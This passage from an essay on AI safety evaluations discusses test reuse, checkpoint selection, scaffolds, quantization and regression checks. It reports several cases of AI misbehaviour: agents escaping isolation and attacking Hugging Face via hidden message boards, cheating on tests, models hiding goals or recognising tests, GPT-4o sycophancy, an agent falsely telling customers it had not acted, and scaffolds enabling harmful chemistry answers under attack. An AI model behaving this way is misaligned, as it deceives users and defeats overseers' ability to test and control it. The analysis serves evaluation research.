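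Another reply is that models have a fairly stable character, so conduct in many varied tests predicts conduct in new situations. Emergent misalignment partly supports this. Training a model to write bad code can change its answers about history and medicine, so its behavior in different domains must be connected, and good behavior may spread in the same way. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark covering 37 kinds of behavior in categories such as honesty and not manipulating people, found consistent structure among them, but also found that models from every family were vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

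But a character can be stable and still depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learned "conditional personas", which appeared only in response to certain cues. If a model behaves well in varied tests, it is less likely to have such a persona for the cues those tests happen to include.

A model that conceals its goals would also have had to avoid slips throughout its training, including when it was less capable. If it slipped on one occasion in 1,000 and people examined 3,000 independent occasions, it would have only about a 5% chance of going undetected. This is a good reason to look for slips, but people need to look during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a released model may show no visible trace of behavior that evaluators could have detected midway through training. A test suite run only on the finished model cannot detect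 those earlier slips, and further training may have eliminated the most visible kinds.

### What earlier tests had shown in July 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss them.

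OpenAI used the failures to write new evaluations, improved the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The failures had first appeared in ordinary use by a small group, where the company could stop them. That counts in favor of the reply about milder cases, but it also shows that these cases may appear only after the planned tests are over. OpenAI concludes that no fixed suite can predict every behavior, and that developers also need monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a deployment.

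The other incident was more serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that, during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July, its models got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model OpenAI used only internally. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

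Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied records at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's summary of their main figures in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days. They were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

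There had been several warning signs, although not all of them came from tests.

| When | What people had observed |
|---|---|
| From May | Agents used unauthorized message boards during training |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests |
| June 27 | A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network |
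| July | Hundreds of agents attacked another company's systems |

After the June alert, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The July attack was new in its scale and its outside victims, which also included a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Unauthorized communication, cheating and movement through the network had all appeared before. This fits the view that dispositions appear early. But early signs prevent harm only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI did not stop the evaluation in time.

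Evidence about the precursors is less independent than evidence about the attack. The outside investigators' data came almost entirely from July 7 to 13, and their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. The account of the earlier message boards comes from an OpenAI presentation.

The agents left a long written record and triggered an alarm weeks before the incident, so they do not look like schemers waiting patiently for a decisive opportunity. They look more like the CoinRun agent, because they competently pursued a passing result into places where nobody wanted them to go. The incident is therefore weak evidence about models that would hide their aims, but it confirms Korzekwa's warning that an AI can cause harm during testing, before anyone decides whether to release it.

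OpenAI argues that the incident overstates the risk from its products. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions. OpenAI also concludes that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Both findings are relevant to a release decision. But if changing the setting can change the rate a hundredfold, a low rate in one setting is poor evidence that the model has a fixed goal across settings.

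## Tests that are reused while the model is being trained

After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the failures and changed the model's training. Both steps were sensible, but they change what a later pass on those evaluations shows. A held-out score certifies a classifier only if the held-out data played no part in choosing that classifier. But developers of frontier models look at test results throughout training and use them to decide what to change and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) to release.

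### Picking the checkpoint that passes

Suppose the payment company saves several checkpoints of its agent, each of which mishandles 1% of invoices. It tests each checkpoint on 300 simulated invoices and releases one that makes no mistakes. By the rule of three, a single checkpoint has only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. With more checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes rises quickly.

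| Checkpoints tested | Chance that at least one has a clean run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 50 | 92% |

These figures assume that the checkpoints fail independently. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other and tend to fail the same tests, so the real chances are lower.

A company that counts its attempts can correct for them with relatively few extra tests. To keep 95% confidence across 20 checkpoints, it needs about 600 tests without a failure instead of 300, and across 1,000 checkpoints about 1,000. It should also report the checkpoints that failed. If 19 checkpoints fail and the twentieth passes, the twentieth was most likely lucky, since the same training produced them all.

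The correction is harder when the results of one round of tests shape the next round of training, because the company can no longer list in advance the models it might have ended up with. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, handle this by measuring how much the developer learned from the tests. If that amounts to $b$ yes-or-no answers, the answers could have steered training in at most $2^b$ ways. The chance that a model with failure rate $\varepsilon$ comes through $m$ tests clean is then at most

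$$2^b(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

For 20 yes-or-no answers and a failure rate of 1%, the company needs about 1,700 clean tests. If its engineers see which of the $m$ tests the agent failed, they learn $m$ answers in a single round, and the formula gives a number above 1 however large $m$ is, so it no longer guarantees anything. But the formula describes the worst case, and the damage in practice may be much smaller.

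### The reusable holdout and the ImageNet replication

Dwork and colleagues used simulated data to show that reusing a test set can greatly inflate a score. They generated 10,000 attributes with no connection to the label that a classifier had to predict, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both the training data and the holdout set, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes.

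Their remedy, an algorithm named Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set.

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms the training figure and reveals nothing else.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
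4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The analyst learns little from each answer, so they can ask a very large number of questions of the holdout set as long as few of them expose overfitting. On the invented data, Thresholdout gave valid estimates of accuracy, and in a second experiment it still let the analyst find 20 attributes that carried information.

The method suits a developer who wants a number and has a random sample from a known distribution. A frontier developer usually meets neither condition. Its tests are hand-written, and an engineer who learns that a model tried to blackmail someone will want to read the transcript, which contains far more information than one noisy number.

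Four years later, a study of real benchmarks was more reassuring about reuse. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could and tested existing classifiers on 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best classifier and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, a much older one.

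The newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If reuse had caused the fall, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. The ranking hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old photographs corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate photographs, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

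The result is reassuring about reusing tests, but it weakens the case for using them to certify a model. Sampling error on 10,000 photographs is at most about one point, yet a careful attempt to recreate the test changed every score by more than ten points.

Frontier safety tests may not hold up as well as ImageNet did. A frontier developer can train a model directly on situations that closely resemble a test, which is stronger feedback than tuning a classifier's settings against a score. A model can also stop misbehaving in one kind of scenario without changing anywhere else, whereas a classifier can hardly gain ten points of accuracy without getting better at recognizing objects.

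### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

In 2025, Anthropic included its first detailed alignment assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to a passage from the card quoted in Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, Anthropic tested continuously throughout fine-tuning and reported on both the final model and earlier trends.

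The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that this procedure would not stop the release of a misaligned model. On his reading, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots, used the results to steer training, and stopped once enough of them came out well, so whatever it released was bound to pass. He described two kinds of misaligned model that would pass. One recognizes tests and behaves well in order to be released. The other has learned the tested cases as exceptions and still behaves badly elsewhere. He strongly doubted that Opus 4 was the first kind, but complained that little of his confidence came from the card, since it would have looked much the same for a deceptive model.

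Several people who had worked on the assessment replied. One co-author said that the team had relied mainly on adaptive methods, such as automated searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, rather than on a fixed set of tests. For instance, people and automated red-teaming had found Opus 4's habit of taking drastic action on its own initiative, though nobody had written tests for it. He conceded that adaptive methods have a similar problem, because a team can also keep training until its best searches stop finding anything. He added that the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment.

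The co-author's second answer was that Anthropic had documented some behaviors without trying to remove them. To reduce blackmail, it had used only general measures meant to improve the model's conduct. In his view, training on examples like the blackmail scenario would have been an unacceptably narrow patch. He first counted the drastic actions the model took on its own initiative among these behaviors, then corrected himself, because Anthropic had made some attempt to reduce them.

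Another co-author disputed the stopping rule. The team had continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch, and it gave less weight to evaluations it had used heavily in training. He acknowledged that the team had not deliberately set any evaluation aside until the end, and he thought a deceptive model would probably have shown signs of deception in an early snapshot.

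The team described the assessment as an incomplete pilot meant to catch obvious warning signs, not as a safety case. It said the argument that Opus 4 could not cause a catastrophe rested mainly on the model's limited capabilities. Some readers found this unsatisfying and asked how Anthropic would get a better method before it needed one, if this one was not good enough to show that a model was safe.

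The reply about adaptive methods is a valid correction, since an unpredictable search is much harder to satisfy by accident than a fixed list. The reply about safety cases was fair in 2025 but covers less now. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that it assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk" and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. A reader can reasonably ask which tests behind such a verdict had also guided training. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related complaint about the same "very low" verdict in that model's card. It argues that some of the card's reassurance goes further than its evidence, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

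### Two ways to reach the same score

Anthropic later ran the experiment that the exchange called for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on examples of good conduct in them. They also tried training it on very different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

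| Training examples | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misconduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to a user with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misconduct on held-out automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of the audit. So two models can both score about 1%, but the score is good evidence about wider conduct for only one of them. To tell which one, a reader has to know what the developer trained on.

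The advice result isn't fully independent of the tests either, because the team compared many sets of examples and could see how each performed in the three scenarios. The audit results are better evidence for it than the 1% figure.

Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on similar scenarios. The co-author had called this kind of patch unacceptable in 2025. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but it still misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

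Using a test to reject models does less harm than training against it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares this to looking for a French speaker. If you ask strangers to translate a phrase until one succeeds, that person probably speaks French. If you put up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a phrase in French, the first passer-by will look it up, whether or not they speak French.

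The post also considers the objection that rejecting models that fail helps little when the test is weak. If 1% of candidate models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A test that aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass one time in 100 would raise that chance to about half. Rejection is therefore more useful the harder it is for a misaligned model to pass by accident or deceit. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that developers have many imperfect signs of alignment and should train on some while reserving others, because the signs they leave out of training determine what they can still measure.

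### Benchmark problems in the training data

A developer can also train on a test without meaning to. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether models had been trained on the answers. For each problem, GPT-5 received the full solution and had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal details of it. An automatic judge rated how much the model revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

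All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one problem and its fix when given little more than the identifying code, and Opus reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model had seen in training, so the audit shows that contamination exists in all three but not how much it raised their scores.

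The benchmark also had flawed problems, which made memorized answers more useful. Experts reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or at least 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. Further gains would have to come largely from problems that a model can hardly solve without having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

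OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work.

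For safety, it matters whether a test's errors make a model look better or worse than it is. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so a low score on a contaminated test of dangerous skills is still reassuring. Tests that reject correct answers make a model look less capable, which could hide a danger. Training on tests of conduct could also hide a danger, because it makes a model look better behaved than it is.

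### Keeping tests in reserve

One way to avoid contamination is to use a test that is newer than the training data. According to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on a mathematics olympiad held after the model's training data ended. Opus 4.8 scored 96.7, and the previous model scored 69.3. An exam like this no longer avoids contamination once its questions enter the next model's training data. Models that can search the web may also find answers during the test. According to its revised card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic blocked leaked answers and reran the problems, and the model still got 8 of 11 right.

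OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and canary strings, which are unusual markers that let developers filter a document out of training data. It also favors tests that experts write privately, as they did for its GDPval benchmark of professional work. Outside evaluators can keep their questions hidden from the developer, but the developer still learns from their reports. For example, Apollo Research advised against releasing an early snapshot of Opus 4, and Anthropic continued training.

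nostalgebraist wanted some evaluations that the developer runs only once, on the final model, as a condition of release. He also saw the difficulty. If the model fails, the developer will try to fix it, and the reserved test has become a guide to training. The formula from Dwork and colleagues suggests a partial answer: let an outside evaluator report only a pass or a fail, and use new questions after each failure. This protects the test but gives engineers little help in finding the fault, which is a high price if the fault is dangerous.

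Reserving a test also takes careful record-keeping. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns the chain of thought, which evaluators read for signs of bad intent. Redwood warns that developers can easily apply training pressure by accident to behavior they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations may then mislead them badly. It adds that training on tempting scenarios may teach a model to recognize tests. If the payment company's engineers copy a few reserved invoices into the training set by mistake, the agent's clean record on them will look exactly like an honest agent's.

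## Whether results carry over to new checkpoints, scaffolds and updates

Even a test that played no part in training describes only the system that the testers ran, and that system is more than a set of weights. It also includes the scaffold, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation), sampling settings such as how long the model may reason, the safeguards, and the access rights to tools and data. One can write the tested object as a list,

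$$S = (\text{weights},\ \text{scaffold},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{settings},\ \text{safeguards},\ \text{access}),$$

and a test result as a statement about that list, such as $R_Q(S) \le 0.001$, a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 over a distribution of situations $Q$. Changing any entry gives a new object $S'$. The old result applies to $S'$ only if somebody tests again or gives a reason why the change does not matter.

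| Part | A change after the payment agent's test | How the result could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer supplies a newer checkpoint | The new version pays when nobody answers |
| Scaffold | New software summarizes long conversations | A summary omits the supervisor's refusal |
| System prompt | The company adds "avoid late payments" | The agent pays in doubtful cases |
| Settings | The company cuts reasoning time to save money | The agent overlooks altered bank details |
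| Safeguards | The bank stops checking small transfers | Mistakes that the bank used to block go through |
| Access | The agent may now open supplier accounts | No test covered this power |

### The o1 that OpenAI tested and the o1 it released

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on December 5, 2024. Readers of the system card soon noticed that it did worse than the earlier o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that some of the tests were run on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi complained that a document meant to show that o1 was safe to release largely described something else.

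Two weeks after the release, OpenAI (2024) added a section to the card saying which checkpoint each test had used. The tests of refusals, jailbreaks and the model's written reasoning used the released version, so part of the complaint was mistaken. But the outside red-teaming and the tests for severe risks, such as help with weapons, used a "near-final" checkpoint. OpenAI argued that those results still applied because the base model was the same and further training had made incremental improvements in how well it followed instructions and formats.

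That argument is weak support for a claim about what a model cannot do. METR, which had tested a version of o1 as an agent, estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Better format-following could turn some of these failures into successes, so even a small training update can matter a great deal to a capability test. Here the model people received was more capable than the one OpenAI had tested for severe risks, so the tests erred toward underestimating the risk. According to a footnote, the card does not cover an improved o1 that OpenAI launched on December 17.

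### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. It could not complete another simulation, "Cooling Tower".

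AISI later received a newer checkpoint. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The paper concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier AI can do.

The doubling on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Reliably detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% would take about 42 attempts with each checkpoint, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. The "Cooling Tower" result is firmer because the newer checkpoint's successes show what it can do, though the older one's failures don't prove that it lacked the ability.

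### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model on two scaffolds. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The table gives some of the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

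| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting had a large effect on one harness and almost none on the other. On the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. An evaluator therefore cannot measure each part's effect separately and add the effects up. Testing every combination is also impractical, since six parts with three options each make 729 systems.

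Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the older GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better when its scaffold kept its reasoning and compressed conversations. Yet the figures that spread in September were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage also compared scores from different harnesses.

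Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and the Provider Adapter harness is better for judging what Astra cannot do.

### Scaffolds and safe conduct

Scaffolds can also change whether a model refuses. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests. They ran each model alone and inside five scaffolds built by other researchers for scientific work. They sent the requests as written and in an adaptive attack, where a program rewords each request based on the model's reply. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer. A plain request counts if any of three replies was harmful.

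| System | GPT-5.2, plain requests | GPT-5.2, adaptive attack | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 56 | 2 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 36 | 60 | 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 76 | 60 | 26 |
| Biomni | 24 | 76 | 56 | 28 |
| STELLA | 2 | 62 | 54 | 30 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 58 | 38 | 8 |

The weights were the same throughout each column. CACTUS made GPT-5.2 harder to attack and GPT-5.5 far easier. The team used only 50 requests and ran the adaptive attack once, so the small differences mean little. The rise from 2% to 60%, or from one request to 30, is much too large to be chance. But copies of GPT-5.5 judged every answer, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers would have worked. Lee and colleagues also do not know which part of each scaffold caused the change.

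Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because the splitting changed the test itself by removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. On otherwise identical questions, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats could change the score by 5 to 20 points.

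These averages combine gains for some models with losses for others. On questions that test for sycophancy, the scaffold that splits tasks made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A developer can therefore infer little about a particular model from a small average effect.

An experiment in a simulated bank comes closest to the payment agent. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open-weight models in five scaffolds on 156 customer cases, with rules based on European financial law. A program scored the cases from the record of actions, without using a language model. Pooled over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, scored 93.6% when a second copy of itself reviewed each action and 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead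 of having them in front of it, which moved it from first among the four models to last. Another model's scores barely changed. The test of whether scaffolds affect models differently fell just short of the usual standard of significance ($p = 0.07$), so the pattern is only suggestive.

In an exploratory analysis, Huyut also found that in 26% of violations the model took the action and then told the customer it had not. A company that retested a new scaffold by reading conversations would have recorded those cases as correct refusals.

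### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Updates to a released model raise the same problem, and a company can follow its testing procedure and still miss an obvious fault. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company had checked before the release.

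| Check before launch | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skill and behavior | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy as a condition of launch |
| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The measures, such as thumbs-up ratings, did not capture sycophancy in enough detail |
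| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave the good scores more weight |

The user trial was a particularly poor check for this fault because people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The developer therefore trained the model for user approval, which helped cause the fault, and then tested it on the same sort of signal, which helped it pass.

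OpenAI believes the sycophancy arose because several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting it. The company tests many small adjustments independently before merging them into one update, and in this case the separate results did not carry over to the combination.

The only warning came from expert testers, who had doubts but hadn't specifically identified sycophancy. Some were more concerned with tone and style. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the launch process. It gave the good quantitative results more weight than the testers' vague doubts and went ahead with the launch.

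Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change shows that a system prompt can alter a model's behavior enough to matter, so testers should report which prompt they used.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behavioral problems, such as deception and unreliability, could now block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to try some updates first on volunteers, and to announce even subtle changes. It also wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". These changes are sensible, but a new sycophancy test only protects against a fault that has already occurred. Giving more weight to testers' unease could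 catch a fault that nobody has a test for, though it would also delay some updates that were fine.

### Changes made by customers and in use

Developers also let customers fine-tune some models on their own data, which produces weights that the system card doesn't cover. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2026, and some of their versions misbehaved almost only when a question resembled the training data. A customer who reran only the standard questions would have concluded that the fine-tuning had done no harm. The training data is the best guide to where such a model has changed, and the customer can use it to write new tests.

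Quantization is a less visible change. To save memory and computation, operators store a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. They can round the weights, the intermediate results of the calculation, and the cache that holds the model's working record of earlier text. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) points out that two systems with identical weights can therefore compute different things. The cache stores "keys", which the model uses to find relevant earlier text, and "values", which hold the content it retrieves. On GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, storing the keys more precisely than the values matched the reference model's predictions more often than other ways of dividing the same memory.

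These differences concern which word the model predicts next, and the experiments did not test refusals or other safe behavior. But if rounding changes the most likely next word once in 1,000 words, a 2,000-word reply has an 86% chance of at least one change, after which the rest of the reply may differ. Most such changes would be harmless, but anyone relying on a safety result needs to check whether they affect it, preferably by running the tests at the precision customers will get.

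A system's behavior can change as it accumulates memory, even if nobody updates it. In the simulated bank, Huyut gave each model a memory of 80 harmless entries about the customer's history. Violations rose from 9.6% to 11.1%, a small increase but larger than chance would easily explain. A test on a new customer with no history would therefore have slightly underestimated the rate. OpenAI likewise reported that users' stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

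A memory doesn't change a model's weights, and an operator can delete it. A system that learned in use would change its weights as people corrected it or accepted its suggestions. AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from a research group at Oxford, describes how this might erode refusals. If users often object that they have a legitimate reason, and most of them do, a model that learns from their satisfaction would gradually refuse less, even with no attacker involved. The essay offers hypothetical scenarios and no measurements, and it says this kind of continual learning has not yet reached frontier models at scale. The GPT-4o update makes the scenario more plausible, because users' approval helped push that model toward agreement in a single step.

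Slow change is hard to catch because each step is too small to detect. If learning raised a failure rate by 1% of its current value each day, comparing each day's model with the previous day's would not reveal the increase, but the rate would be six times as high after six months. The operator has to keep comparing the current model with the version that passed the original tests.

### Ways to argue that a result carries over

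Developers usually check whether results carry over by rerunning a fixed set of old tests, called a regression suite, after every change. The suite takes few resources to run and catches known faults that return. It gives no information about behavior that nobody included in the tests, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, and it becomes less informative if developers use its results to train the next version.

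A more sensitive method is to give the old and new systems the same inputs and look only at the cases where their results differ. In the simulated bank, adding the long memory turned 11 of 624 cases from compliant to violating and 2 from violating to compliant, a net increase of 9 violations, or 1.4 percentage points. Because the cases were otherwise identical, the uncertainty depends mainly on those 13 changes, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.6 points. If two separate sets of 624 cases had produced the same rates, the interval would run from about −1.9 to 4.8 points, too wide to show whether the memory did any harm.

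Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, since a small test usually detects nothing. Gringras therefore used equivalence testing, a method from clinical trials. The researcher chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. With a margin of two points, the two scaffolds that lowered safety scores by 0.8 points passed, even though the data showed that the drop was real. The bank's memory would fail this test because the data do not rule out an effect of 2.4 points, though the estimate is below two. A margin of two points is also far too wide for a serious failure that should happen less than once in 1,000 uses.

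For rare failures, a developer can use the fact that the new system can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two act differently. Let $D$ be the probability that they act differently in a random situation from $Q$. Then

$$R_Q(S') \le R_Q(S) + D.$$

Suppose the payment agent has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The company then changes the system prompt, replays 30,000 past invoices through both versions, and gets the same decision from both every time. By the rule of three, the rate $D$ at which the versions disagree is below 1 in 10,000, so the new version's failure rate is below 1.1 in 1,000. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%. This takes much less work than new tests because nobody has to judge whether the 30,000 decisions were correct.

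The method has two limits. First, the invoices must come from the same distribution $Q$ as the original tests, so a set without unanswered requests would again fail to separate a cautious agent from a permissive one. Second, $D$ must be small. A rounded or lightly edited version of a model may agree with the original almost everywhere, but a new generation will not, since developers build it to behave differently. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations suit that case better because they estimate the new model's own failure rate.

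Eamaz and Soltanalian turn a similar idea into formal certificates for quantized models. One bounds how much worse a compressed model's predictions are on average than the original's, counting only the cases that got worse so that improvements elsewhere can't offset them. Another identifies weights that an operator may remove or flip in sign without changing any prediction on a stated set of texts. The stated guarantee covers only prediction on text like the sample, for models much smaller than frontier systems. Certifying that a model will still refuse dangerous requests after compression would require the same kind of proof for refusals under attack, where the inputs do not come from a known distribution.

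Test results for the parts of a system may not carry over to the whole. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 1% of invoices, and a second copy of the same model checks its work and also fails 1% of the time. Both would fail on only 0.01% of invoices if their failures were independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both were copies of one model, they failed together on 90.0% of the tasks where either failed. With that much overlap, the two copies in the example would fail together on about 0.95% of invoices, nearly a hundred times the rate for independent failures. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly.

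The reviewer in the simulated bank cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4%, but it did not help with the 14-day limit for cancelling a loan, probably because it miscounted the days just as the agent had. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often the parts succeed together and calculating the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements. For one chain of four agents, this guaranteed a reliability of at least 25%, which rose to 41% when they added more joint measurements. These figures are low, but they don't assume that the parts fail independently, an assumption the data contradict.

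### When the rules call for new tests

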